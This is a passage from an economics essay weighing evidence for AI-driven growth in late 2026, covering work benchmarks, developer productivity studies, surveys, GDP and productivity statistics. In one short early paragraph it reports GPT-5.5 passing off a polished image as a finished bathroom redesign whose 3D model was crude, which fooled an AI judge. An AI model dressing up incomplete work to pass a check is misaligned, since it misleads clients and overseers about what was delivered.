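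Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. Half of these projects cost $200 or less when a person did them, so using Fable 5 might save little on a small job.

The Center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it first adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface detail. A judge can only catch this by examining the 3D file, which takes the same software skills that the agents lack. A firm that relied on one AI system to check another could be fooled in the same way.

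METR's approach doesn't work on these projects, because a model's success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the human time increases. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. On GDPval, by contrast, win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. The time a person needs therefore seems to be a fair guide to difficulty in programming and some office work, but a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any two-day job.

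The automation rate also doesn't measure the share of all remote work that AI can do, because the projects leave out some kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming because their evaluators couldn't easily judge it, though programming is one of the things AI does best. They also excluded tutoring, teamwork and other work that involves talking to the client, which probably makes the score too high. The set of projects is fixed, so it will become dated, but it avoids a problem with measuring the share of jobs on sites like Upwork that AI could do. Second Thoughts had suggested that measure, but noted that people would stop posting jobs AI could do, so the share would stay near zero however good AI became.

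### Matching chatbot conversations to occupations

GDPval covers 44 occupations, under 5 percent of those in the American government's catalogue. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan and colleagues tried to cover them all. They started by gathering 4.5 million chatbot conversations that users had agreed to make public and matching them to the catalogue's 2,087 "detailed work activities", such as developing instructional materials.

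Comparing every conversation with every activity would have taken more than nine billion judgments, so Wan and colleagues first reduced the number of comparisons. Software turned each conversation and each work task into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. For each task related to the 200 most promising activities, they took the 300 conversations with the closest numbers. Language models then judged whether each conversation was a real match, over six rounds that began with the cheapest model. The last step removed homework, jokes and requests that nobody could answer from the text. When the team checked 50 matches by hand, 91 percent were right.

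Only 143 activities, about 7 percent, ended up with the 50 requests needed for a test. For the others, a language model played a worker and described a prompt that had supposedly saved it time on the task. A stronger model then rejected any prompt that was unrealistic or impossible to answer. An AI judge scores each model by comparing its answers with those of o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

Wan and colleagues estimate that writing requests for GDPval's occupations cost them less than $1,000, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval. They admit that GDPval's tasks are better because they require a finished product, such as a legal brief, and not just help with the research for one. The problems with AI judges on freelance projects are another reason for caution. Wan and colleagues also tested only ten models, most of them older or cheaper, so the results can't show what the strongest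 models can do at work. OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b did best on the tests built from real conversations.

Their estimates of time saved are more useful here because they also recorded why a chatbot would save little time on a given task. Higher exam scores would remove none of the obstacles they recorded. The most common was that somebody had to be physically present or handle something. Others were the need for live conversation or for monitoring events as they happen, privacy rules, and company software that the chatbot couldn't reach.

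### How much an exam score still tells

The same model can do well on one test and badly on another. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9 percent on GPQA Diamond but completed only three of the 240 freelance projects. The gap between the two work tests is almost as wide. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent of its comparisons on GDPval but completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. GDPval's experts mostly judged documents, whereas the freelance clients often wanted videos and 3D models. Paid work, like intelligence, takes many forms, so using one of these scores as the share of work AI can do makes the answer depend on the choice of test.

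Still, it doesn't follow that exam scores are useless. Wan and colleagues cite research by Ho and colleagues which found that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI relies on this pattern in its Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has one overall ability and each test has its own difficulty and steepness *a*, and finds the numbers that best fit all the published results:

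expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

This gives an S-shaped curve. A gain in ability raises the score most on tests of moderate difficulty, and hardly at all on tests that are far too easy or hard. If *a* is 1, the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent on the freelance projects takes 2 units of ability. The same 2 units would lift an exam score of 92 percent to just under 99. So the same level of ability can produce high exam scores and very low work scores, and an improvement that looks trivial on exams can come with a large one on work tests. It was therefore risky to take comfort from the 2.5 percent score of October 2025.

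The index itself uses a different scale, on which GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026.

Some evidence suggests that this common ability extends to work. Within an occupation, Wan and colleagues' scores ranked models in roughly the same order as GDPval, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their tests usually predicted GDPval results at least as well as general benchmarks did. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's performance on more than 6,000 written tasks, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many kinds of task at once, and rarely jumps ahead in a few. A rising general ability would be expected to produce this pattern, although the study only included tasks that a language model could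 address in text.

But an exam can only help estimate a model's ability. We can find out how difficult a job is only by having models try it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. This is good evidence that Astra is more capable than Gemini 3 Pro, and it probably means that Fable 5's 15.8 percent is already out of date as a measure of the best models. The score doesn't show how many of the 240 clients Astra would satisfy.

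Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, similarly expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rise. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

People may not use AI for the tasks where it tests well. Wan and colleagues' estimates of savings predict Claude use, but only weakly. About one in five of the tasks where they predicted large savings had noticeable use, and their figures imply something like one in twenty for the rest of the catalogue. Other chatbots may have a different pattern.

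They leave it to later research whether such measures predict wages, employment or productivity. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't settle this either, since neither measures what happens when a firm uses a model. Plotting test scores against AI companies' revenue would prove little, because both have risen steeply for years and would correlate even if neither affected the other. It would be more convincing to check whether output per hour rose most in the occupations where scores had risen most.

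## Trials with workers and records from firms

Most evidence on how output changes after a firm adopts AI comes from customer support and software development, because employers in both fields already count the tasks each worker finishes.

### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. An AI assistant read each customer's messages and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company gave agents the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare each agent's change in output with that of colleagues who didn't have it yet. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15 percent, so each problem took about 13 percent less time. Acemoglu's estimate used 14 percent, from a draft of the same study.

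New and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced agents became only a little faster, and their work got slightly worse. The economists think the assistant learned the habits of the company's best agents and spread them to everyone else. Such gains stop once the weaker agents have caught up. The assistant predates ChatGPT, though, and a current model might also help the best agents.

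The company's total output did not necessarily rise by 15 percent either. Customers have a limited number of problems, so a faster support department will probably answer sooner or employ fewer people.

### METR's trials with software developers

Early trials with programmers also found gains. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task, and AI cut the time they needed by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error. Giving everyone the same task makes their times easier to compare, but the result may not carry over to the daily work of most developers, who mainly work on code they already know.

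METR tested AI on that kind of work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The developers listed the bugs and features they wanted to work on, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

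Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, though the data were reasonably compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from 2 to 39 percent (the confidence interval). The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards, some of them unwritten. AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best, where they needed less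 help. Becker and colleagues offer these explanations cautiously, because they examined 21 possible causes with only 16 developers. They also think AI could speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The developers defined each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting their work into smaller pieces. When they could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Measuring productivity by lines of code could therefore have shown a large gain in the same trial.

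In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of them, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One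 described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can change its result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to 9.5 hours each and the other two to 1 hour each. AI saves 22 percent of the total time, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5 percent.

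Task time also became harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent by deliberately assuming large gains for the missing tasks and developers. That shows how far the missing cases could plausibly move the estimate, but it depends on guesses about work that nobody timed.

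Developers had also been selective about tasks in the first trial. One of them wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that they hadn't wanted to risk losing AI on important or daunting tasks. The 19 percent figure may therefore have somewhat overstated the slowdown even in 2025, and it is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. The developers still mistakenly believed they were faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

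### A company that tried to double its output

Researchers can study company records without needing anyone to agree to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set them the goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the product. The company paid for the AI tools and didn't limit their use, so He, Agarwal and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

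The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things changed over the same period, so He and colleagues compared each developer who took up AI with coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use.

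Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use it, and someone who is having a productive year will generate more AI-written code for that reason alone. Averaged over all the months in which people used AI, regardless of how much they used it, the estimated gain is 22 percent. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The evidence that AI raised output at this company is strong, but the effect could easily be half the headline doubling or less.

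The extra pull requests seem to reflect real additional work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured what the added code was worth to the company or its customers, and some of the extra fixes may have repaired bugs that AI introduced.

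Output rose by 44 percent in projects started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, where the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. METR's first trial used projects that were ten years old on average, which may partly explain why its result was so different.

The added code strained the people who reviewed it. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved many more without commenting.

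Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures are coarse and would miss a security hole or code that nobody at the company understands. Saving reviewers' time may therefore lead to expensive repairs later.

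Its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, though $856 a month is still small compared with a software engineer's salary.

A gain of 46 percent in about a year is faster than the growth rate in the claim, but it measures code changes at a company that was unusually keen on AI, in an occupation where the tools are unusually advanced. For the whole economy to grow that fast, workers in most other occupations would have to match that gain and repeat it the next year.

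### From written code to software people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains beyond pull requests, which customers don't pay for. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

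The table shows how much each kind of output rose between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code while a developer types. Some AI agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and others work on a task alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three added |
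|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 25% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The widely reported figure of 180 percent is the rounded total for commits. It adds results from different groups of developers, some from 2022 and some from 2025, so no single group went through all three increases.

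The averages also give every developer equal weight, regardless of output. After adopting agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter of developers made 217 percent more commits and the most active quarter made 62 percent more. Weighting each quarter of developers by its earlier output lowers the average gain from 109 percent to roughly 70 percent. Some of the remaining gain may reflect developers adopting new tools just as they become busier. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, were still making 23 percent more commits months later, although Docker itself may have helped them.

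The gain from AI shrinks as code moves toward release. Part of the increase in lines of code comes from AI's verbose style. Several commits can go into one pull request, which someone has to review. Before a release, people must test the whole product and decide that it is ready. Writing code faster does little to speed up these steps.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a model of these stages to the results for autocomplete. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. That is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, and it is based on the introduction of AI into one kind of work rather than on past changes in wages. The estimate is still rough because it rests on one tool and assumes that every stage works in the same way. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised.

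With their numbers, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20 percent, so if the model is roughly right, the agents must have helped with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from commits and pull requests, which also rose more than predicted. They expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages of development.

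The figure for releases is less certain than those for code. Most developers rarely publish a release, so the estimate covers only the minority who had published one shortly before adopting AI. It also varies by tool, with releases rising 29 percent among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's or OpenAI's agents. This difference may be because Claude Code's early users were more skilled.

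The effect looks much smaller across programmers in general. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained software to recognise AI-written code and estimated that in the United States, AI writes 29 percent of new functions in Python, a popular programming language. With their data set (2026), they published an estimate that this use of AI raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Much of the AI's code probably replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

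Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the additional software. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google's Android store increased modestly after a long decline. Yet the total use of each month's new apps during their first three months stayed flat or fell in all three stores. Use was measured by downloads in Google's stores and by customer ratings in Apple's.

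A growing share of the new software attracted almost no users. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the added apps were mostly not reaching users. This seems a little too strong for Chrome, because the number of new extensions grew by more than the share with at least ten users fell. More extensions than before probably reached ten users, even though total downloads didn't rise. People also have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from an older one without raising the total.

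The rise in coding had not yet led to any visible rise in use of the software in these app stores. This could mean that the new apps were poor, or that people hadn't found them yet. The records cover little more than a year of AI agents, and good software can take longer than three months to become popular. App stores also leave out most business software, including the kind sold by the company that He and colleagues studied.

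### What workers and companies report

Surveys can cover jobs that leave no such records, but respondents have to estimate how they would have done without AI, which they can't observe. METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording.

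The two answers differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. But without AI, the researcher might not have thought the chart worth making, so it may add little to the project.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the mistaken beliefs in its first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. Few of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

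Workers across a wider range of companies reported much smaller gains. *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?* (Fisher, 2025) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which AI saved workers an average of 2.8 percent of their time, about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. The survey found no visible change in their earnings or hours. Much of the difference from METR's results is probably due to who answered, since half of METR's respondents regularly used Claude Code.

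*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, found that AI adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. It used to ask only about AI used to produce goods or services, and now asks about use in any part of the business. The narrower question produced lower figures, so joining the two series shows a jump in adoption that came from the new wording. Under both versions, a firm that uses a chatbot once a week counts the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

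The consultancy McKinsey found in its survey *The state of AI in 2025* that large companies were more likely than smaller ones to be expanding AI across the business. Yet among companies of all sizes, only 39 percent of respondents reported any effect on operating profit.

This fits the pattern in software, where large gains in one task had smaller effects on later stages of the work. But a low share is weak evidence that AI wasn't helping. McKinsey's measure records only whether a firm saw any effect on profit, not how large the gain was. Managers may also find it hard to separate AI's effect on profit from other changes that year. And if competing firms all adopt the same tools, they may have to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices. Output could then rise across the economy without any of those firms reporting higher profits.

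## What GDP and productivity statistics show so far

If competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers, the gain should still show up in real GDP, because people get more for the same money. But GDP also counts the construction of AI data centres, which can lift growth for a while even if nobody gets much use out of AI.

### Spending on AI and gains from using it

GDP counts a data centre as investment while a company is building and equipping it. This spending adds to growth only when it rises from one year to the next. If firms spend $300 billion on data centres one year and $500 billion the next, the extra $200 billion adds about 0.7 percent to a $30 trillion economy, leaving imports aside. Spending $500 billion again the year after would add nothing to growth, and spending less would reduce it.

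Using AI raises GDP in a different way, by letting people produce more per hour. This is the effect that matters for the claim about 40 percent growth, and it's harder to find. The accounts of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, have no line for AI, according to its paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In the paper's main model, AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

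AI companies' revenue is easier to observe. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion for OpenAI the same month. The two figures together equal about 0.35 percent of a $30 trillion economy, and some of the revenue comes from customers abroad. A household's subscription counts in GDP as consumption, but a bakery's is a cost of making bread, so it counts only as part of the price of the bread. The revenue therefore shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but not how much more they produce with it.

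### What the Federal Reserve economists found

Carollo and colleagues looked for both effects in the American economy and found large investment but little change in productivity. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it predates the summer's growth figures and GPT-6 Astra.

The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported the Federal Reserve paper's main figures in *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). Planned investment in new data centres exceeded $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. These plans are spread over several years, and developers may abandon some. In the paper's middle scenario, yearly investment related to data centres passes $880 billion by the end of 2027, more than 2 percent of GDP. About half the spending goes on imports. Shortages of power, water or equipment could slow construction, and the wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five.

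Even much higher spending would not bring explosive growth by itself. 金融界 also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that cloud computing companies will increase their investment from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027. If they spent all of that increase in the United States and none of it on imports, it would add about 2.4 percentage points to one year's growth. To add as much again the next year, they would have to raise investment by an even larger amount.

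Companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast. According to Carollo and colleagues, these companies now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, which is total sales before subtracting what companies buy from others. AI companies pay other firms heavily for computing, so their contribution to GDP is smaller than their sales.

So far AI has pushed some prices up. In the year to March 2026, prices rose by almost 8 percent in a group of consumer goods that includes computers, video equipment and software, after falling by about 3 percent a year for three years. Data centres compete with households for memory chips, and software companies may be charging for new AI features. Carollo and colleagues think these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. Price rises like these are to be expected when firms are buying equipment for a new technology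 faster than suppliers can make it, and the technology has not yet made much else cheaper.

They describe AI's effect on total productivity as small so far. American productivity growth has picked up, but they think the causes mostly predate the spread of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. They still expect large and lasting gains later.

Some workers can make real gains from AI even if the total effect is small. According to 金融界's account of the paper, more than 40 percent of workers use AI in their jobs, but only about 10 percent use it every day. If the daily users had become 20 percent more productive since ChatGPT came out and everyone else had gained nothing, output per hour would be 2 percent higher, or about 0.6 percent a year over three and a half years. Productivity growth can easily change by more than that from one quarter to the next for unrelated reasons.

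### Imported chips and the rival estimates for 2025

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians calculate it mostly from what people buy:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, of which $6 billion buys servers from Taiwan and $4 billion pays American builders and suppliers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. Statisticians subtract the servers because investment already includes them, not because they reduce American output.

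Imports of AI equipment have little net effect on measured GDP, because the equipment is subtracted as an import but also added as investment or inventories. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *Интеллект мешает росту* (2026), wrongly concluded that AI investment was holding back American growth. It cited an estimate by analysts at the firm Eiler that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026, but the same equipment added roughly 1.5 points through investment or inventories. The American work of building the data centres also adds to growth.

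Much of the disagreement about 2025 also comes from how economists treat imports. According to Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of that year. His figure doesn't deduct imported equipment. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, took imports into account and put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

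An example shows how both can be close to right. A $200 billion rise in AI spending adds 0.67 percentage points to growth in a $30 trillion economy if imports are not deducted. If they are, it adds 0.33 points when half the increase goes on imports and 0.07 points when nine tenths does. The economy grew by 2.2 percent in 2025, so these contributions would be 30, 15 and 3 percent of the year's growth. But in a weak half-year, with growth at an annual rate of 0.75 percent, the same 0.67 points would be about 90 percent of growth. AI spending can therefore account for a large share of growth either because it rose a lot or because the rest of the economy grew very little.

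Economists also have to decide which spending counts as AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers. They then subtract net imports of computers, but reduce the deduction because some of those imports are laptops and other goods for households. By this method, AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though the amount varied considerably between quarters. They admit that the categories include things that have little to do with AI, such as power equipment for ordinary factories. Company accounts have the same problem. Amazon spends more than any other big technology company, but servers and networking gear made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025.

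None of these estimates shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Some of the builders and electricity used for AI would have gone to other projects. But AI has also raised share prices, and people who feel richer spend more, as Federal Reserve vice chair Philip Jefferson said in a speech reported in Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. The national accounts record this spending as ordinary consumption.

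### Growth and productivity in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). The BEA's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reported that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent. Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3 percent, which he attributed partly to competition from data centres.

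On 25 November the BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth to 4.3 percent. Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reported that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because another agency had revised its software prices. If software prices are revised down, the same spending counts as more software, so real GDP can rise even if spending doesn't change. A separate measure based on what people and firms earn grew by 4.4 percent, which makes it less likely that the strong quarter was just an error in measuring output.

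An annual rate of 4.3 percent is good growth for a rich country, but it means the economy grew by only 1.1 percent during the quarter. At 40 percent a year, it would have grown by 8.8 percent. Most of the 4.3 percent didn't come directly from AI investment. The analysts in Коммерсантъ attributed 2.8 points to consumer spending and 1 point to government spending, which leaves half a point for all investment and trade combined. However, wealthy households were spending more partly because their AI shares had gone up.

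The Bureau of Labor Statistics published third-quarter productivity figures on 5 November, before the GDP revision. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, because output rose at a 3.7 percent rate while hours hardly changed. The GDP revision will probably raise the productivity figure too. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on the same release, adds revised figures for 2024 and 2025.

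| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019, average | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026, average | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The 3.6 percent is the most encouraging recent figure, but productivity grew by 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter, no faster than its average since 2019. Productivity also grew faster in 2024 than in 2025, when models were better and more firms used them. This supports Carollo and colleagues' view that AI did not cause most of the pickup.

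Other changes may have raised productivity too. Mint suggests that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. This can raise the average even if no individual worker becomes more productive. Mint also points out that output has grown faster than employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

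Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947. The share would be expected to fall if machines were taking over people's tasks, but it can also fall because firms keep more of their income as profit for other reasons, and the figure doesn't show which happened.

### Productivity after adjusting for how hard people and machines work

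Output per hour rises when TFP improves, but also when workers get more equipment. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the standard calculation is

growth in output per hour ≈ TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

If capital's share of income is one third, a 3 percent rise in capital per hour worked adds about 1 percentage point to growth in output per hour, even if total factor productivity doesn't change. Data centres are capital, so a construction boom can raise output per hour before firms learn to use AI well.

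TFP can seem to rise just because demand is strong. A bakery with more orders may run its ovens for two shifts and push its staff to work harder. It then makes more bread with the same ovens, so its measured TFP rises although the bakery hasn't learned anything. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes utilisation-adjusted TFP, which removes this effect by estimating how hard people work and how many hours firms run their equipment. It also removes changes in the quality of labour, according to the newsletter The Overshoot. Errors in measuring hours or equipment still affect it.

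The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that output per hour and adjusted total factor productivity (TFP) grew together after the pandemic, but that adjusted TFP has since grown only modestly and fallen behind. The bank uses a statistical model that treats history as a series of long periods of fast or slow productivity growth and estimates the probability that the economy is in a fast one. With data to the end of 2025, the estimate was about 57 percent based on output per hour, but only 21 percent based on adjusted TFP.

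The late 1990s looked similar at first. Output per hour began growing faster than TFP around mid-1996. When the bank's economists reran their model using only data up to 1997, the results didn't establish with certainty that a boom had begun, though one had. The mixed signals of 2025 therefore don't rule out a boom now. But false starts can produce mixed signals too, and one earlier boom doesn't show how often such signals are followed by one.

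Poleg, in *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted*, charts the San Francisco series up to June 2026 and sees no sustained acceleration. But he uses five-year averages to smooth out noise, so a recent improvement might hardly show. An extra percentage point of growth in the latest year would raise his line by only 0.2 points.

Even if the economy were certainly in one of the "fast" periods in the bank's model, like the boom of 1995 to 2004, productivity would have to grow more than ten times faster to reach the claimed 40 percent.

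If AI were causing the improvement, productivity should be speeding up most in the industries best suited to it. Soto and colleagues compare industries more exposed to AI, namely information, finance and professional services, with less exposed ones such as construction and hospitality. Productivity seems to have grown faster in the more exposed industries, but they were already ahead before AI spread, and the gap hasn't clearly widened. A widening gap would be better evidence of AI's effect than one strong quarter for the whole economy.

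Officials looking at the same figures disagree about what comes next. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thinks AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth "substantially higher than the long-run average". Jefferson expects AI to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually". Neither official quantifies the gain, and growth of 4 percent could fit both forecasts.

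### Young workers' employment

The most disputed evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. A study by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which Carollo and colleagues cite, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent compared with older workers in those jobs and with workers in less exposed ones. The study's August 2026 update put the gap at 19 percent. Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than laying people off. A possible reason is that beginners do more of the standard tasks that are easy to write down, while experienced staff have knowledge of the firm that an AI system lacks.

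A gap like this can also have other causes. For example, technology companies, which employ many young programmers, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews recent studies, finds the evidence inconclusive and describes claims of harm to particular groups as premature. The BEA paper even finds that AI is associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, although it looks at whole industries rather than particular jobs.

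Even if the 16 percent is right and AI caused all of it, the effect on total output would be small. Suppose young people in exposed jobs make up 2 percent of the workforce. Losing 16 percent of those jobs would reduce employment by about 0.3 percent. If firms produced as much without those workers, output per hour would get a one-time increase of about 0.3 percent. The job losses could matter a great deal to people looking for that work, but a productivity gain of that size isn't a sign of explosive growth.

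### What GDP could be missing

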